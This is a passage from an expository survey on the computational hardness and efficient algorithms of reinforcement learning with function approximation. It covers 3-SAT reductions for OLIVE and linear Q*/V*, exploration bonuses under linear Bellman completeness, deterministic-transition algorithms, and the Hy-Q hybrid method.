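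Linear regression also searches a huge class, but it is fast because the problem is convex: every point between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. The optimistic algorithms lose this property because their tests compare a hypothesis at step $h$ with its own maximum over actions at step $h+1$. Suppose a next state has two actions with unknown values $x$ and $y$, and the data require $\max(x,y)=1$. Both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ satisfy this, but their midpoint, $(0.5,0.5)$, does not. The learner in effect has to guess which action is better in each next state, and $n$ such states allow $2^n$ combinations of guesses. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, point out that all three algorithms must solve nonconvex problems even when every hypothesis is linear.

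Fitted Q-iteration avoids the problem by working backwards. When it fits the function at step $h$, it has already fixed the function at step $h+1$, so the maximum is a known number and each fit is an ordinary regression. However, it has no built-in way to explore, so it needs data that already cover the important states. Most of the efficient algorithms below keep this step-by-step regression and add a way to explore.

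### Choosing OLIVE's next policy is NP-hard

*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann et al., 2018) proves that OLIVE's search is NP-hard even in tabular MDPs. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

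The proof turns a formula into an MDP. Each variable $x_i$ has two final states, $x_i^0$ for false and $x_i^1$ for true. Each clause also has a state, and an action called "solve" leads from the start to a random clause's state. Each clause's state has seven actions, one for each way of making at least one of the clause's three parts true. Each action leads to one of the three matching final states with equal probability. For the clause above, the action that makes only "not $x_2$" true leads to $x_1^0$, $x_2^0$ or $x_3^1$.

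Data from earlier rounds force the predicted values of $x_i^0$ and $x_i^1$ to sum to 1. A hypothesis can predict a value of 1 for "solve" only if every clause has an action whose three final states all have value 1. At most one state in each pair can have value 1, so these states describe an assignment that makes every clause true. The highest predicted value is therefore 1 exactly when the formula has a solution. Dann and colleagues also show that such constraints arise in an actual run of OLIVE, and that finding even an approximately optimistic hypothesis is hard.

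The hardness result also covers learners that can call standard optimisation routines, such as cost-sensitive classification, linear programming and least-squares regression. In a tabular MDP all three run in polynomial time, so if OLIVE could be run with a polynomial number of calls to them, 3-SAT could be solved in polynomial time.

This hardness comes from OLIVE's rule for choosing policies. Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions solves tabular MDPs in polynomial time. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient algorithm for problems with low Bellman rank.

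The same paper gives one, VALOR, for the special case in which the learner sees rich observations and the transitions among $S$ hidden states are deterministic. A given sequence of actions then always leads to the same hidden state, so the learner can return there and store an estimate of its optimal value. VALOR explores the tree of action sequences. At each new node, it computes the highest and lowest average values predicted by the functions that agree with the stored estimates. If the two are close, it adopts their midpoint and stops exploring below that node. Otherwise it continues down the tree.

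Because the next-step values are stored numbers, finding a policy is a classification problem, and finding the highest and lowest predictions is a linear program. VALOR needs on the order of $S^3H^8A\log(|G||\Pi|)/\epsilon^5$ episodes, where $G$ and $\Pi$ are the classes of value functions and policies. This bound grows faster with $S$, $H$ and $1/\epsilon$ than the bound for Krishnamurthy and colleagues' earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem, so VALOR runs faster but generally needs more episodes. VALOR is unlikely to extend to random transitions, because the learner could not reliably return to a chosen hidden state.

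### Linear $Q^*/V^*$ is easy to learn but hard to compute

BiLin-UCB learns linear $Q^*/V^*$ problems with polynomially many episodes. However, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can learn them unless NP = RP. This holds even with two actions and deterministic transitions, and even if the learner only needs to get within $\tfrac14$ of the optimal value. If NP = RP, a polynomial-time randomised algorithm could solve 3-SAT with a small chance of error, which is about as implausible as P = NP.

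The construction with three actions is the simplest. Take a formula with $v$ variables and exactly one solution, $w^*$. Each state holds an assignment $w$, and the learner sees the first clause that $w$ violates. Its three actions each flip one variable in that clause. Since $w^*$ satisfies the clause, at least one of the three variables has the wrong value, and flipping it brings $w$ one step closer to $w^*$. The episode ends when the learner reaches $w^*$ or has made $H=v^r$ flips, where $r$ is a parameter of the construction. The learner then receives a reward of 1 with probability

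$$\Big(1-\frac{l+\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)}{H+v}\Big)^r,$$

where $l$ is the number of flips so far and $\mathrm{dist}$ counts the variables on which $w$ and $w^*$ differ.

A correct flip raises $l$ by one and lowers the distance by one, which leaves this probability unchanged, while a wrong flip lowers the probability. The formula therefore also gives the optimal value in every state. The formula is a polynomial of degree $r$ in the entries of $w^*$, so $V^*$ is linear in at most $2v^r$ features, one for each product of up to $r$ entries. $Q^*$ is linear too, because transitions are deterministic and there are no intermediate rewards.

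With $v=100$ and $r=3$, there are about two million features. A learner that corrects one variable at a time reaches $w^*$ within 100 flips and almost certainly gets the reward. A learner that never finds $w^*$ gets a reward with probability at most about $10^{-12}$. This probability shrinks roughly as $v^{-r^2}$, while the number of features grows only as $v^r$. For a learner that runs in time $d^q$, choosing $r=8q$ makes rewards too rare to observe without finding $w^*$.

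Such a learner would give us a fast way to solve the formula. We run it on a simulation of the environment, computing the transitions and features from the formula. Only the reward after a failed search depends on knowing $w^*$, so we always report zero for it, which is unlikely to affect the learner. If the learner finds a good policy, that policy leads to $w^*$. Valiant and Vazirani proved that restricting the problem to formulas with at most one solution does not make it easy.

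BiLin-UCB needs few episodes here because it does the hard computation before the first one, when it discards every hypothesis whose $V$-function differs from the maximum of its $Q$-function in some state. A hypothesis may take the solution to be some other assignment $w'$, which violates a clause. Repeatedly flipping variables towards $w'$ eventually reaches a state where every available flip moves away from $w'$. The hypothesis's $V$-function differs from the maximum of its $Q$-function there, so BiLin-UCB discards it. Discarding all such hypotheses needs no rewards, but it amounts to solving the formula.

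This result requires noisy rewards. If the rewards were deterministic, the learner could solve the problem in polynomial time using the list of known values described in the previous section.

### From no polynomial algorithm to exponential time

A stronger assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, also rules out some algorithms that are only slightly slower than polynomial time. The hypothesis is that, for some constant $c>0$, no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with $v$ variables in time $2^{cv}$. Under this hypothesis, the 2022 construction gives a lower bound on running time of about $d^{\log d/\log\log d}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

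Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, raised it to

$$\exp\big(\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/4})\big)$$

for problems with three actions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Known algorithms take time of about $\exp(\min(d,\sqrt H))$, so the exponents still differ. When the number of features is allowed to grow as $H^{\log H}$, the lower bound becomes $\exp(\sqrt H)$, which nearly matches in $H$.

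The 2022 bound was weaker because a learner that played long enough would eventually see rewards from failed searches, and these rewards contain information about $w^*$. The new construction makes them exponentially rare. An exponentially small value function would normally need too many features, so the game proceeds in rounds. In each round the learner goes through the variables and decides which to flip, and every flip lowers the final reward. The factor for each round is a low-degree polynomial that approximates an exponential, which keeps the optimal values linear in a manageable number of features.

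A learner could avoid this penalty by never flipping, so the game also forces flips by presenting violated clauses. To ensure there are enough violated clauses, the proof uses formulas that either have a solution or have at least a fixed fraction of their clauses violated by every assignment. If the learner reaches an assignment that violates a smaller fraction, the formula must have a solution.

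### Linear Q-functions for only some policies

If the features represent the Q-function of every policy, polynomial-time algorithms exist for learners with a simulator. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, asked whether representing the Q-functions of a limited set of policies is enough. Their learner only has to match the best policy in that set.

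In the first result, the set contains the greedy policies of all linear functions of a second known feature map. Finding a policy whose value is within 0.05 of the best in this set is NP-hard. The second result uses softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. For a small enough constant error, the running time must be exponential in about $d^{1/3}$, assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis. Both results hold even with a simulator that can start from any state and action, so the difficulty does not come only from having to reach the right states.

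Every policy in these infinite sets has a linear Q-function, but this is not enough for efficient computation. An algorithm that improves its policy step by step may pass through policies outside the set, whose Q-functions the features cannot represent.

### Why exploration bonuses fail under linear Bellman completeness

Linear Bellman completeness is more promising because it makes every regression in fitted Q-iteration well-posed, so a learner with good data can find a good policy quickly. The remaining problem is collecting such data. This is also easy in a linear MDP, which is a narrower model. The learner adds a bonus to the reward of each state-action pair whose features point in a little-explored direction, then runs fitted Q-iteration on the modified rewards.

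The bonus is typically a quadratic function of the features, or the square root of one. In a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the current features, so the regression still works after the learner adds the bonus. Linear Bellman completeness guarantees this linearity only for the maximum over actions of a linear function, and a quadratic bonus does not have that form.

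A two-step example shows how adding a bonus can break completeness. At the first step the learner can play safe or gamble, and both actions have the same single feature, equal to 1. Playing safe leads to a state with feature 0, and gambling leads to a state with feature 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The second step has only one action, and there are no rewards. A linear function $\theta\phi$ at the second step has an expected value of zero after either first action, so completeness holds. A bonus of $\phi^2$ at the second step has an expected value of 0 after playing safe and 1 after gambling, but a linear function must give both first actions the same value because they have the same feature.

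The other standard approach is to build a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach every state about as often as any policy could. Proofs for this approach usually replace the environment with one in which rarely visited states end the episode. This barely changes any policy's value, but Golowich and Moitra note that it breaks linear Bellman completeness. In the example, ending the episode on arrival at the state with feature 1 would change the expected value after gambling from 0 to $-\theta/2$ but leave the value after playing safe at 0. If the state were rarer, the change would be smaller, but the two actions' values would still differ.

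### Reachable features and few actions

Zanette and colleagues avoided the problem in 2020 by assuming that some policy reaches every direction in feature space. Their algorithm, FRANCIS, runs in polynomial time and works with random transitions. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) calls the 2020 assumption strong. It excludes environments in which some features rarely vary, even if those features have almost no effect on the reward.

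Golowich and Moitra removed the reachability assumption for problems with few actions. They looked for bonuses compatible with completeness, which they call Bellman-linear, meaning that the expected bonus at the next step is linear in the current features. By completeness, $\max_a\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ has this property for every $\theta$, and sums of such functions have it too. For example, adding the maxima for $\theta$ and $-\theta$ gives the largest difference the choice of action can make to $\theta^\top\phi$ in a state. Some functions that are far from linear are therefore allowed, although the usual quadratic bonus is not.

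The hard part is to find a Bellman-linear function that is large enough wherever the learner needs to explore but doesn't distort its values too much. With the bonuses they construct, an optimistic version of a classic dynamic-programming method needs

$$\Big(\frac{HdA}{\epsilon}\Big)^{O(A)}$$

episodes, and its running time has the same form. This is polynomial for any fixed number of actions. If we take the exponent to be exactly $A$, with $d=5$, $H=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the expression is a million for 2 actions and about $10^{37}$ for 10.

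The number of episodes grows as fast as the running time, although the slow optimistic algorithms need only polynomially many episodes. Golowich and Moitra find this dependence unusual and leave open whether a better algorithm exists or a lower bound rules one out. With 2 actions, the result shows that ordinary bonuses fail because of their form, and that rewarding exploration locally can still work.

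### Deterministic transitions

If transitions are deterministic, the number of actions no longer has to be small. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu et al., 2024) allows random rewards and starting states. Its algorithm explores by adding random noise to the regression estimates, but only in the directions of feature space that the data do not yet cover. The estimates are already accurate in the covered directions, so noise there would not help. In the uncovered directions, the noise sometimes makes the estimates optimistic enough for the learner to explore. Each useful exploration covers a new direction, and there are only $d$ directions at each step.

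The algorithm is efficient only if the learner can maximise $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ over all states and actions at once. Mhammedi and colleagues object that algorithms for linear MDPs only need to find the best action in a given state, which is easy when there are few enough actions to list. Searching over all states is much harder when the states are, for example, camera images, because the learner would have to know which images are possible.

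The 2026 algorithm needs only the best action in a given state, and so it is fully efficient when there are finitely many actions. If there are too many to list, it needs a routine that finds this action, but the number of episodes does not grow with the number of actions. It first explores without using the rewards:

1. At step $h$, the learner keeps a subspace of the feature directions it has already found.
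2. For each direction perpendicular to this subspace, it uses fitted Q-iteration to find policies that push the features as far as possible along it, in either sense.
3. It runs these policies and counts how often their features fall outside the subspace. If the fraction exceeds about $\epsilon/(4Hd)$, it keeps the policy and adds a new direction to the subspace.
4. When no policy passes this test, it moves on to the next step.

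The regressions have no noise because the transitions are deterministic and the learner chooses the artificial reward. They are therefore exact in almost all the relevant states, which keeps small errors from growing from one step to the next. Earlier methods based on approximate policy covers could not guarantee this under linear Bellman completeness.

Random starting states create a further difficulty, because a direction that appears in one episode may never appear again. The algorithm needs directions that later data are likely to cover. The proof considers $n+1$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions, drawn independently from the same distribution. The vectors that lie outside the span of all the others are linearly independent, so there are at most $d$ of them. By symmetry, the last vector is one of these with probability at most $d/(n+1)$. With $d=5$ and $n=999$, the probability that the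 last vector lies outside the span of the previous ones is at most 0.5%.

In the second phase, the learner uses a well-spread set of policies to estimate the weights of the reward function at each step. It then plans as if these estimates were the true rewards. This avoids the assumption in earlier work that the weights of all the relevant Q-functions are of moderate size. Applying the Bellman operator repeatedly can make those weights extremely large even when the Q-values are small. When rewards are at most 1 per step, estimating the rewards alone takes at least on the order of $d^5H^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes. For $d=5$, $H=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about $3\times10^8$ episodes.

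None of this carries over directly to random transitions, which add noise to the regressions even when the rewards are known. In July 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues still described the general problem, with random transitions and no limit on the number of actions, as open.

### Frozen Policy Iteration

The same restriction to deterministic transitions appears when the features represent the Q-function of every policy. For Frozen Policy Iteration, the algorithm from the previous section, Ke and colleagues give a running time of order $HT^2A$ times a polynomial in $d$. The algorithm needs no optimisation oracle because it only compares the available actions. The $T^2$ factor still makes it slow over a million episodes, since each decision may require going through much of the stored data.

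Ke and colleagues argue that deterministic transitions are common in practice. In standard control benchmarks such as CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, the randomness comes mainly from the starting position. Atari games are also deterministic if the experimenter turns off the option that randomly repeats actions.

In tests on CartPole and a similar task, InvertedPendulum, a simple version of the algorithm used features that divide each dimension of the state into four tiles. Averaged over five runs, it did better than a version that kept updating its policy in well-explored states. This supports freezing the policy in those states, but the two tasks are small, and the comparison was only with the unfrozen version. The regret bound also extends to nonlinear functions with small eluder dimension $d_E$, where it is of order $\sqrt{H^6\,T\,d_E\log N}$, with $N$ the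 covering number.

### Offline data in place of optimism

*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) showed that optimism can be unnecessary when the learner already has some useful offline data, such as recordings of a competent human. The paper's algorithm, Hy-Q, needs no optimisation other than regression. It runs fitted Q-iteration on the offline data together with everything it has collected so far, follows the resulting greedy policy, adds the new data and repeats.

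To see why this works, let $\pi_c$ be a good policy that the offline data cover, and let $f$ be the current hypothesis. The amount by which the learner falls short of $\pi_c$ has two parts:

$$V^{\pi_c}-V^{\pi_f}=\big(V^{\pi_c}-V_f\big)+\big(V_f-V^{\pi_f}\big).$$

The second part is the sum of the average Bellman errors of $f$ under its own policy. If the environment has low bilinear rank, the argument for BiLin-UCB applies, so a hypothesis that fits the past online data cannot keep having large errors under new policies.

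Optimism made the first part at most zero. Without it, $f$ might underestimate $\pi_c$ and never lead the learner to try it. But predicted values at each step are maxima over actions, so they are at least as high as the values $f$ gives to the actions of $\pi_c$. Applying this from the first step to the last gives

$$V^{\pi_c}-V_f\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[(\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}-f_h)(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

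These are Bellman errors in the states that $\pi_c$ visits, and the regression keeps them small because the offline data cover those states. If the data cover $\pi_c$ to within a factor of 10 and the mean squared Bellman error on the data is $10^{-5}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each term by $\sqrt{10\times10^{-5}}=0.01$. Over 10 steps, $f$ underestimates the value of $\pi_c$ by at most 0.1.

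Hy-Q's offline data need to cover only one good policy, whereas fitted Q-iteration on offline data alone generally needs them to cover every policy it might output. Xie and colleagues pointed out that online learning does not become easier merely because data covering the optimal policy exist. The learner has to have the data, so that it can use them to decide where to explore. Hy-Q still needs Bellman completeness for its regressions. It is also guaranteed to compete only with policies that the data cover, which may all be mediocre. But data collected by a mediocre policy may also cover much better ones if that policy often tries different actions.

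Song and colleagues also tested Hy-Q with neural networks. It outperformed online, offline and hybrid methods on benchmarks including Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random exploration almost never finds a reward.
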